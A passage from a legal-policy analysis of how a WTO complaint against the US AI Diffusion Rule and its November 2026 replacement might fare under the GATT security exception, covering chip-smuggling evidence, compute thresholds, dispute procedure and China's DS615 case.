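The category is also largely military. When BIS reviews an application on regional stability grounds, its regulations require it to consider whether the export could add to a country's military capabilities in a way that upsets a region's military balance. Later in the same preamble, BIS says the rule changes the regulations "for items controlled for national security reasons". A complainant that built its case on the first phrase would lose credibility when the United States quoted the second.

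Domestic labels can still count as evidence. Russia pointed out that it had adopted its 2016 transit limits under a law on sanctions against threats to national security. The WTO panel accepted this as a sign that Russia's president and security council saw such a threat. A panel could treat the American statute and the BIS category the same way, and most of that evidence would favour the United States.

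A complainant would have a better target in the phrase "national security and foreign policy", which BIS repeats throughout the preamble. The United States Studies Centre notes that American export controls in general serve both purposes. Foreign policy includes much that is not essential to security. BIS wrote, for instance, that validated status would support American policy on global development. A complainant could ask the United States to say which purpose each limit served. The offer of higher caps would be awkward for the United States to explain, because the White House tied it partly to cooperation on clean energy.

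### How many chips reached China

BIS's own account of diversion through Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries was thin. It named none of the countries and gave no numbers.

Researchers and prosecutors have since supplied some evidence of smuggling. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If these had all been H100s, they would have filled a Tier 2 country's three-year cap almost three times over. The range is very wide, as expected for an illegal trade, but even the low end is a substantial number of chips.

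Two criminal cases involve shipments through Southeast Asia. In November 2025 the US Justice Department charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the indictment, 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. In February 2025 prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million. Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the servers had gone on to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips, but that the authorities did not yet know whether the servers had stayed there.

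This is good evidence for the licence requirement. Before the rule, BIS did not generally require a licence to send these chips to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, so it had no routine chance to ask who the buyer was. A panel would also want this kind of evidence under the military-supply limb, especially alongside the reports that the Chinese military had obtained Nvidia chips.

The evidence supports the cap less strongly. A smuggler who invents a Malaysian customer is breaking the law however much of its cap Malaysia has used. The cap would have limited how much a smuggler could get through fraudulently obtained licences, but honest buyers would have had to compete for the same allowance.

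The small-order exception makes this worse. The 400 A100s in the American case come to about 2 million TPP, less than a tenth of what one buyer could receive each year without a licence and below the 3.2 million at which an exporter had to notify BIS before shipping. The exporter would still have needed a signed certificate from the buyer and would have had to send it to BIS within 30 days, which would have left a record. But a network of about 80 apparently unrelated companies could have ordered almost 140,000 H100s in a year without any licence application.

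### Did the limits match the dangers?

Under the plausibility test, a panel asks only whether a security measure is too remote from the danger to be a believable response to it, although the military-supply limb requires a closer relationship. A complainant would therefore point to dangers the rule did not address, or to low-risk trade that it restricted.

#### Published weights

BIS controlled closed weights but exempted published ones, which anyone can download, including terrorists and the Chinese army. A Brazilian company that had trained a powerful model on American chips needed a licence to copy the weights to its own servers in Zurich, but not to publish them. Harithas (2025) argues that the rule might push foreign developers towards open models as an "escape hatch".

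BIS replied that no known open model had yet passed the 10^26 threshold, and that the best closed models were more powerful. It also thought that open models did more good than harm for now, because they let independent researchers study safety and small companies build products such as translation tools. BIS promised to keep watching the risks.

This is a reasonable answer for January 2025. Governments often tolerate a smaller danger because removing it would be too burdensome, and few companies would give away a very expensive model just to avoid a licence. The answer would have become a poor one if open models had caught up while the control stayed the same. BIS had partly provided for that by exempting closed models no more capable than the best open one.

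#### Online access

The rule also left people free to use advanced models over the internet. A beginner who wanted help with a pathogen would surely try a chatbot before trying to steal a model's weights.

BIS answered that developers build safeguards into their online services, and that someone who holds the weights can remove these more easily. The developer can also close an abuser's account, but nobody can recall a stolen copy. This argument is convincing for model weights, but it depends on developers behaving well. Anthropic, for example, chose to keep Mythos Preview from the general public, which the AI Diffusion Rule would not have required.

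The answer is weaker for chips. The rule restricted renting out computing power to train the most advanced models, but a Chinese company could still rent chips abroad to run models. If the worry was foreign military planning, running a model matters as much as training one. BIS did not address Chinese companies' remote use of chips more generally until November 2026.

#### One cap for Iceland and Malaysia

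BIS accepted that the risk of diversion "varies between different destinations and end users", but it gave Iceland and Malaysia the same cap, even though both criminal cases above involve Malaysia but not Iceland.

The United States would argue that the cap was only a starting point. BIS could double it for a government that gave assurances, and could weigh a country's particular risks when reviewing each licence. A single figure was also quick to apply, and it let BIS avoid ranking more than a hundred countries by how far it trusted them.

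That would probably be enough to make the cap plausible as a temporary measure. It is weak evidence of a "close and genuine" relationship between the cap and military supply, because BIS chose the number without looking at any particular country. The United States could fill this gap for Malaysia with later evidence, but it might have none for Iceland.

#### Twelve months behind the frontier

The limits on national validated end users kept each operator about a year behind the largest clusters. One objection is that a model that can help build a weapon is no safer a year later. A year's head start is also worth a lot of money to an American developer.

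BIS argued that the delay would give government and industry time to understand each generation of models and prepare defences before the technology spread. The Mythos case suggests that this can work, at least for hacking. Anthropic gave the restricted model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. If Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, a twelve-month delay is roughly the right length. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because developing vaccines and improving the screening of DNA orders can take much longer than a year.

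The delay would also have been easier to defend if it had applied to everyone outside the United States. Instead, a French company could immediately build as large a cluster as it could afford, while a Swiss operator with audited security had to stay a generation behind.

#### The computing threshold

BIS set the threshold for controlling model weights at 10^26 training operations because models below that level were already stored around the world, and because government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities much easier. BIS said it would consider replacing computation with a better measure of a model's ability if one appeared.

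The chip limits do not match this threshold. The table shows how long the permitted numbers of H100s would take to train a model with 10^26 operations. These times are based on the assumption that training achieves 40 percent of the chip's maximum 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second, which is half its maximum 8-bit speed.

| Limit | H100s | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
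| One buyer's small orders for a year | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| National validated end user, early 2025 | 40,000 | 73 days |
| Country cap | 49,900 | 59 days |
| Country cap with the maximum increase | 99,800 | 29 days |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 319,900 | 9 days |

A company that obtained all the chips in one country's cap could thus have trained a model at the threshold in two months. It could have run the model in its own data centre without a licence for the weights, as long as it did not send them abroad or give them to anyone else. BIS wanted to keep Tier 2 behind the frontier, which it expected to move far beyond 10^26 by 2027. The United States would therefore reply that the caps were never meant to stop a model at that threshold.

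The frontier advanced with less computation than BIS expected. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, and that these included some that advanced the frontier. The AI Diffusion Rule would not have controlled the weights of any model below that threshold, however dangerous the model was.

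Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in AI models' ability to better algorithms. If he is right, keeping an operator's chips one generation behind does not keep its models one generation behind. But he also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which supports BIS's decision to control chips. The threshold for weights has become much more outdated than the hardware controls.

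### January 2025 or later facts?

Which facts a panel would consider matters a good deal, but no panel has decided whether events after a government adopts a security measure can make the measure more or less plausible under Article XXI.

The existing panel reports lean towards assessing a measure as of the time it was adopted. The 2019 panel asked whether it was implausible that Russia "implemented" its measures to protect its security, a question about why Russia acted. The panel in the Saudi case repeated this wording, but it also asked in the present tense whether it was implausible that the member "considers" its actions necessary, and it treated the Saudi measures as continuing.

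A 2001 Appellate Body ruling supports the same conclusion. It concerned a limit on cotton yarn from Pakistan that the United States had imposed to protect its own industry. The Appellate Body held that a panel must put itself in the government's place at the time of the decision and ignore evidence that did not yet exist. It left open whether good faith would require a government to withdraw a measure if later evidence showed that the facts behind it had never been true. The case arose under a textiles agreement, so a panel on chips would not have to follow it, but the reasoning is sensible. Otherwise, a government that acted early on a real warning could lose its case because the disaster did not happen.

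On this approach, the trial by Hong and colleagues would not count against the rule's adoption, because the models it tested came out after January 2025. Epoch AI's findings about Mythos would not help the United States either. Anthropic disclosed information about its training computation two weeks after BIS had formally rescinded the rule. Grunewald and Fist published their smuggling estimate in June 2025, but it covers 2024, so the United States could offer it as proof of a danger that existed when the rule was adopted. A panel applying the strict version of the cotton yarn ruling would exclude even that estimate, but a panel applying a good-faith test would have less reason to exclude it.

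Later facts would matter more if a panel treated the rule as a continuing measure, as the Saudi panel did with the measures in its case. BIS had promised to review the caps every year and to look for better metrics than computation. A government that keeps its threshold after learning that it no longer identifies dangerous models has a weaker claim to good faith than one that made an honest forecast. Later evidence would also carry more weight under the exception for life and health, where the panel judges necessity for itself.

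Article XXI protects action that a member "considers necessary". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS told its officials on 13 May 2025 not to enforce the rule. This may be the later development most damaging to a US defence under Article XXI, because the United States would then have had a hard time saying that it still considered the rule necessary.

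## Bringing a complaint after the rescission

A government can still request WTO consultations about the AI Diffusion Rule, but it would gain little. BIS repealed the country tiers, the caps and the controls on model weights in November 2026, and WTO remedies apply only to a government's future conduct. A complaint about the controls that replaced the rule would be more useful, especially for the five countries that BIS now singles out. The United States could still block a ruling against it by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

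### What the rescission did

The Commerce Department wrote that it had "announced" a rescission in the web version of its May 2025 press release, but that it had "initiated" one in the PDF. The department later told GAO that it had only begun the rescission process. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a regulation, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

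It had not done so, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Congress could have voted to cancel the non-enforcement policy, but the President could have vetoed the measure. Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the AI Diffusion Rule, partly because the government has five years to bring an export control case.

BIS also kept using the rule's text. In January 2026 it eased its policy on chips for China by amending a paragraph that the AI Diffusion Rule had created, and it left the surrounding provisions in place. The rollback had also raised doubt about whether the bureau's 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) reports that on 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed the requirement was still in force.

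BIS formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, lists the deleted provisions: the worldwide licence requirement, the list of Tier 1 countries and their licence exception, the small-order exception, the data-centre limits, and the controls on model weights, including those trained abroad. Gayed calls this a repeal of the entire rule. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS repealed "most" of it, which is more accurate because the exception for chip makers and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule survived.

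An ordinary Swiss company can therefore order 20,000 H100s without a licence again, as long as its data centre will not supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers. A buyer in Kazakhstan is worse off on paper than under the AI Diffusion Rule. It needs a licence under the 2023 controls, which BIS has restored, and it has lost the small-order exception.

### Why the filing date matters

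A government that filed in early 2025 would have challenged a published rule that companies did not yet have to obey. GATT practice allows this. In 1987 a panel ruled on an American tax on imported chemicals that would not take effect until 1989, reasoning that companies plan ahead and that the law required officials to apply the tax. The panel declined to condemn a penalty rate in the same law, because officials could still write regulations that made the penalty unnecessary. The AI Diffusion Rule is more like the tax, because it had a fixed compliance date and would bind exporters unless BIS changed it, although the United States could have compared it to the penalty rate because BIS was still taking comments.

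Between May 2025 and November 2026 the rule was law, but BIS did not enforce it. A complainant could rely on a 1992 case in which Canada challenged American state laws on beer and wine. The United States argued that Massachusetts was not enforcing one of these laws, but the panel held that the law was still mandatory and could still influence companies' decisions. Pillsbury's advice to exporters is good evidence of such influence. The United States would reply that BIS had publicly promised the whole market that it would not enforce the rule, which should have reassured most companies.

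The rule's rescission does not automatically defeat a complaint filed now. In a 2005 dispute over American cotton subsidies, the Appellate Body held that Brazil could challenge payments under expired programmes, because a measure can keep affecting trade after its legal basis ends. Lasting effects are much harder to find for a chip rule that BIS never enforced than for payments to farmers, which can depress prices for years. A complainant could point to data-centre projects that companies moved or shrank in early 2025, or to the theoretical liability of exporters that ignored the rule before its repeal.

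Panels have usually been unwilling to rule on a measure that ended before they were set up. In 1997 Argentina revoked its minimum duties on footwear eleven days before the WTO established a panel. The United States, which had brought the case, still wanted a ruling because Argentina could easily reinstate them. The panel refused, saying it would not assume bad faith. The United States could cite that decision against a complainant worried that a future administration might revive the caps.

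A withdrawal during a case has less effect. In the wool shirts dispute, the United States lifted its import limit while the panel was finishing its work, and the panel issued its report anyway because India had not agreed to end the case. In another dispute, a US funding law that blocked imports of Chinese poultry expired partway through. The panel still ruled against the United States in 2010 but made no recommendation, because there was nothing left to correct. In 2018, in a case about European duties on plastic from Pakistan, the Appellate Body confirmed that a panel may decide whether an expired measure still needs a ruling.

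If Switzerland had obtained a panel in the summer of 2025, the panel would probably have ruled on the caps despite the later repeal. A panel set up in 2027 would probably decline to rule on them unless the complainant could show that the rule was still affecting trade.

### From consultations to an empty court

The United States would have ten days to reply to a request for consultations and 30 days to begin talks. If it missed either deadline, the complainant could immediately request a panel.

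The complainant should draft its request for consultations carefully, because the later request for a panel cannot differ much from it. The panel request must identify the specific measures and the legal basis of the complaint. The USTR filed a submission on this point in a 2023 dispute between the European Union and China, so American lawyers would probably notice a mismatch between the two requests.

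A complainant also benefits from mentioning amendments and replacements in its panel request. In a 2002 case about Chile's import duties on farm products, the Appellate Body reviewed the duty system as Chile had amended it during the case, because the panel request was broad enough and the amendment had not changed the system's essential nature. It did not want complainants to have to chase a "moving target". A 2025 complaint with similar wording might have covered the foreign direct product provisions that BIS kept. It probably would not have covered the new licence requirement for five countries, which works quite differently from the tiers.

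Other governments could join the consultations only with the respondent's consent, which the United States refused to give Russia in China's case. At the panel stage, any member with a substantial interest can make submissions without that consent.

If a member requested consultations on 7 December 2026, it could normally request a panel from 5 February 2027. Once the Dispute Settlement Body had set up the panel, the parties would have to agree on panelists or ask the WTO's Director-General to appoint them. A panel report before 2028 would be quick.

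WTO members adopt a panel report within 60 days unless they all agree to reject it or one side appeals. An appeal suspends adoption until the Appellate Body finishes its review, which it cannot do because it has no members. Lawyers call this appealing "into the void". The United States has done it before and would have strong reason to do it again.

Some members, including the European Union, China, Brazil and Singapore, have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators instead. The United States has not joined. It could agree to arbitrate an appeal in a single case, but this is unlikely because it says panels cannot review its security decisions.

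A panel report would still have some use. The European Union and Brazil have passed laws that let them retaliate when an opponent blocks a panel report by appealing to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear appeals. The WTO would not have authorised the retaliation, and the United States would call it illegal, but a favourable report would give it some legitimacy. The power to retaliate makes Brazil a more credible complainant about the November 2026 rule than Thailand, which has fewer ways to put pressure on Washington.

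### No compensation for lost time

If the United States accepted a ruling against it, it would have a reasonable period to comply, usually no more than 15 months. If it failed to comply, the complainant could negotiate compensation, typically lower tariffs on other goods, or seek permission to suspend trade concessions worth as much as the continuing harm. Arbitrators calculate that harm from the end of the compliance period, so earlier losses do not count.

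One panel departed from this approach in 2000, when it found that Australia had to recover an illegal subsidy of 30 million Australian dollars from a maker of car leather. The ruling rested on special wording in the subsidies agreement. Many governments criticised it, including the United States, which had won the case but had not asked for full repayment.

A Swiss data-centre company that cancelled a project in March 2025 because of the cap could not recover its costs at the WTO, even if Switzerland won on every claim. The United States has already done what a panel would recommend, by removing the cap.

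A non-violation complaint, which the Biden administration suggested as the proper remedy for security measures, would not help much either. The complainant has to show that it lost a benefit it could reasonably have expected from a trade concession, and countries negotiate mostly about import tariffs. A US promise to charge no duty on Swiss chips gives Switzerland no obvious reason to expect a supply of American chips.

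### China's complaint

China's complaint, DS615, shows how a government can use the WTO dispute system without seeking a ruling. China filed its request for consultations, *United States – Measures on Certain Semiconductor and Other Products* (Delegation of China, 2022), on 12 December 2022, about two months after the first chip controls. It alleged that the United States was stretching the concept of national security (Kanth, 2022, *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*). Its commerce ministry called the case "a necessary way to address our concerns" (Inquirer, *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*).

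The United States agreed to talk but maintained that security is not a matter for the WTO. It repeated this position in February 2023, when the USTR wrote to Taiwan about joining the consultations.

China could have requested a panel at any time since 10 February 2023, but by early 2026 it had not done so. Instead, it widened the complaint in September 2023 and again on 10 January 2025, about five weeks after new US controls on memory chips.

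China has not explained the delay, but several reasons are plausible. The United States would appeal any defeat to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, so the ruling would not be adopted. A panel might also accept the American security defence, which would leave China worse off than an unresolved complaint does. And a narrow reading of the security exception could make it harder for China to defend its own limits on exports of critical minerals. Keeping the case open takes little effort and puts China's objections on record.

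DS615 appears never to have covered the AI Diffusion Rule. The last known expansion of the dispute came three days before the rule took effect. On 13 January 2025 China's commerce ministry accused the Biden administration of ignoring industry's objections, abusing export controls and breaking multilateral trade rules. It promised "necessary measures" to protect China's interests. At the WTO, the obvious measure would have been to expand the dispute a third time, but China had little reason to rush, since the rule added few restrictions on Chinese buyers and Donald Trump was about to take office.

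China reacted similarly to the November 2026 rule. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) carried a commerce ministry statement threatening countermeasures if Washington persisted. The ministry said the United States was undermining the international trade order and called for consultation, but did not mention DS615 or any other step at the WTO.

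### Easier terms for China than for Cambodia

The Trump administration dropped the tiers, but its controls also treat countries differently. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review for chips going to users in China and Macau if they were below 21,000 TPP and below a memory bandwidth limit. BIS named Nvidia's H200 as an example, and the older H100 is also below both limits.

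The presumption of denial remained for the other arms-embargoed countries. A Cambodian bank that wanted H100s therefore faced a stricter policy than a Chinese one, although American fears about military AI centre on China. Cambodia, a WTO member, would have a straightforward MFN claim. The presumption also remained for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H100s in Shanghai than in Frankfurt. BIS gave no reason for this, though one may have been that chips in third countries are harder to trace.

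To qualify for the easier review, exporters had to meet conditions that look commercial:

- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- Sales to China could not delay any American customer's order.
- Making the chips could not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
- An American laboratory had to test the chips in the United States before they went to China.

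The first condition is a quota under which Nvidia, if it shipped a million H200s to American customers, could apply to send as many as 500,000 to China. That is about ten times the number of H100s that Switzerland could have bought under its three-year cap. BIS said the quota was meant to keep other countries' computing power from overtaking that of the United States, which is at least partly a security argument. The rule about delays is harder to explain on security grounds, because a delay for an American customer doesn't make a chip more dangerous in a Chinese army laboratory.

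The United States might instead invoke the GATT's exception for critical shortages. But that exception covers temporary measures, and BIS set no end date.

The testing condition also meant that chips made in Taiwan had to pass through the United States on their way to China. The day before the rule took effect, President Trump had imposed a 25 percent tariff on some advanced chips entering the country. Because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, a complainant would ask whether the testing was meant to find forbidden chips or to collect the tariff.

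### Chips in exchange for investment

Some governments have obtained chips through investment deals. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department had licensed Nvidia sales to the United Arab Emirates after the Emirates made plans to invest an equal amount in the United States.

If investment in the United States was a condition of the licences, it would be harder to defend than the higher caps that the AI Diffusion Rule offered in return for security assurances. The 1952 ruling on Belgium's levy rejected even a condition based on another country's social policy. The security exception would help little, because money invested in Texas does not make a data centre in Abu Dhabi more secure. The United States would have to show that the real reason for the licences was security guarantees, which were also part of its negotiations with the Emirates.

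### A recall of two models

BIS now intervenes case by case on AI models instead of applying a general rule. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let the company restore them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the government calls its framework voluntary.

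An order that removes a model for everyone does not discriminate between countries, so it raises no MFN problem. If the government later let a company restore service in some countries and not others, an MFN claim would fall under the GATS, because customers use these models as an online service. A complainant would have trouble proving how the government decides, because an individual order may come with no public reasons, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule published its tiers, caps and presumptions.

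### The November 2026 rule

The rule that repealed the AI Diffusion Rule contains two new controls relevant to a complaint, and the United States could defend one much more easily than the other.

The control on **remote access** requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies based in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS had said since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule mostly works around that position by controlling the chips instead of the rental. It also covers data centres that already have their chips. Those that were serving such customers before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

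This control violates Article XI, as other discretionary licences do. But it applies in both Germany and Malaysia, so neither could easily claim that the United States had treated its chip imports worse than the other's. China would have the better grievance, but the GATS protects suppliers of services, not their customers. The GATS would therefore help a Chinese cloud company that rents servers abroad to serve its clients more than one that rents them for its own use.

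The link to security is also closer than it was for the caps. BIS left out systems that recommend products or videos because it did not think they posed the same threat. It also reviews applications case by case. But the control still covers every Chinese company above the threshold, including those with no military customers, and BIS listed "algorithmic theft" among the dangers, which sounds more like a commercial concern than a military one.

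The five-country requirement is closer to the old tiers. Chips for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand need a licence, while chips for the Philippines do not. This difference in treatment very probably breaks Article I. The United States would have a better defence than it had for Iceland's cap, because BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and prosecutors have brought smuggling cases involving three of them. It would need separate evidence for the other two, Brazil and Indonesia. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, which makes the list quick to update but open to political pressure.

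Companies that are based in the United States or have an American parent do not need this licence if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian or German company can. Gayed, who writes a newsletter for investors, welcomes this as a rule that "explicitly favors" American companies over foreign competitors. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a German company could at least have applied for the same universal status as an American one.

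The MFN rule does not apply to this preference because it covers only differences in treatment between foreign countries. A complainant would have to rely on the GATS national treatment rule, which forbids a government from favouring its own service suppliers, but only in sectors it has opened. The United States would answer that it can inspect and punish American companies more easily than foreign ones. That is a reasonable argument for lighter checks on American companies, but a German company that accepted the same inspections could ask why it still needed a licence.

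BIS also threatened to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion and to lower their status under US export controls. If the United States restricted imports of Malaysian furniture because Malaysia had failed to stop chip smugglers, that would be a new breach, which it would have to defend separately.

BIS has said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The United States could cite the Council's role as evidence of a security purpose, while a complainant would point to the Treasury's role.

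BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Brazil or Malaysia could both submit a comment and request WTO consultations before then. A comment asking for the evidence behind a country's listing would be useful later whether or not BIS answered it.

### What a compliant design would need

Only automatic licences clearly satisfy Article XI, but a government that wants to stop chips from reaching the Chinese military has to be able to refuse a sale. It will therefore need the security exception for at least part of its system, though it can keep that part small and well supported by evidence.

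The largest improvement would have been to base the rules on the buyer and the data centre instead of the country. BIS could have applied the security standards for validated end users to every large buyer and automatically licensed those that met them. Officials could still have refused a buyer when they had evidence against that buyer, such as links to a known smuggler.

BIS would have had to drop the country caps. If it thought that very large clusters were dangerous even at secure sites, it could have limited each site's size according to its security, using the same scale in every country. Equal treatment of this kind would have slowed some projects in Germany and Japan, and American cloud companies would have disliked it, but it would also have been good evidence that the limits were about security.

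Some countries present a higher risk than others, and a government may want extra checks for them. A list of such countries would still break the MFN rule, and the shrimp rulings suggest that defending it would require published criteria related to diversion, a way for a country to apply for removal, and written reasons for each decision. The criteria should not include cooperation on clean energy or investment in the United States. The November 2026 rule gives a reason for its five-country list but lacks the rest of this procedure.

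For model weights, BIS could have dropped the headquarters test for companies outside the arms-embargoed countries. A Swiss host that met the same standards as a French one could then have stored the same model. The threshold would also need regular review, since the number of training operations has become a poor guide to what a model can do.

A preamble that names one security interest and shows how each limit serves it is much easier to defend than one that also celebrates American leadership. BIS could keep sensitive evidence secret, but it should publish enough to justify each restriction. It should also notify the WTO of the controls and set a date on which they expire unless BIS renews them.

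This design would slow BIS somewhat, because inspecting data centres takes more staff than publishing a list of 18 partners. It would also give the United States somewhat less bargaining power, because a Tier 2 government that could qualify under published standards would have less reason to offer concessions. But the German and Swiss companies that each wanted 20,000 H100s would have filled in the same forms and passed the same inspection, and BIS could have refused the Swiss order only if it found a problem with the buyer.
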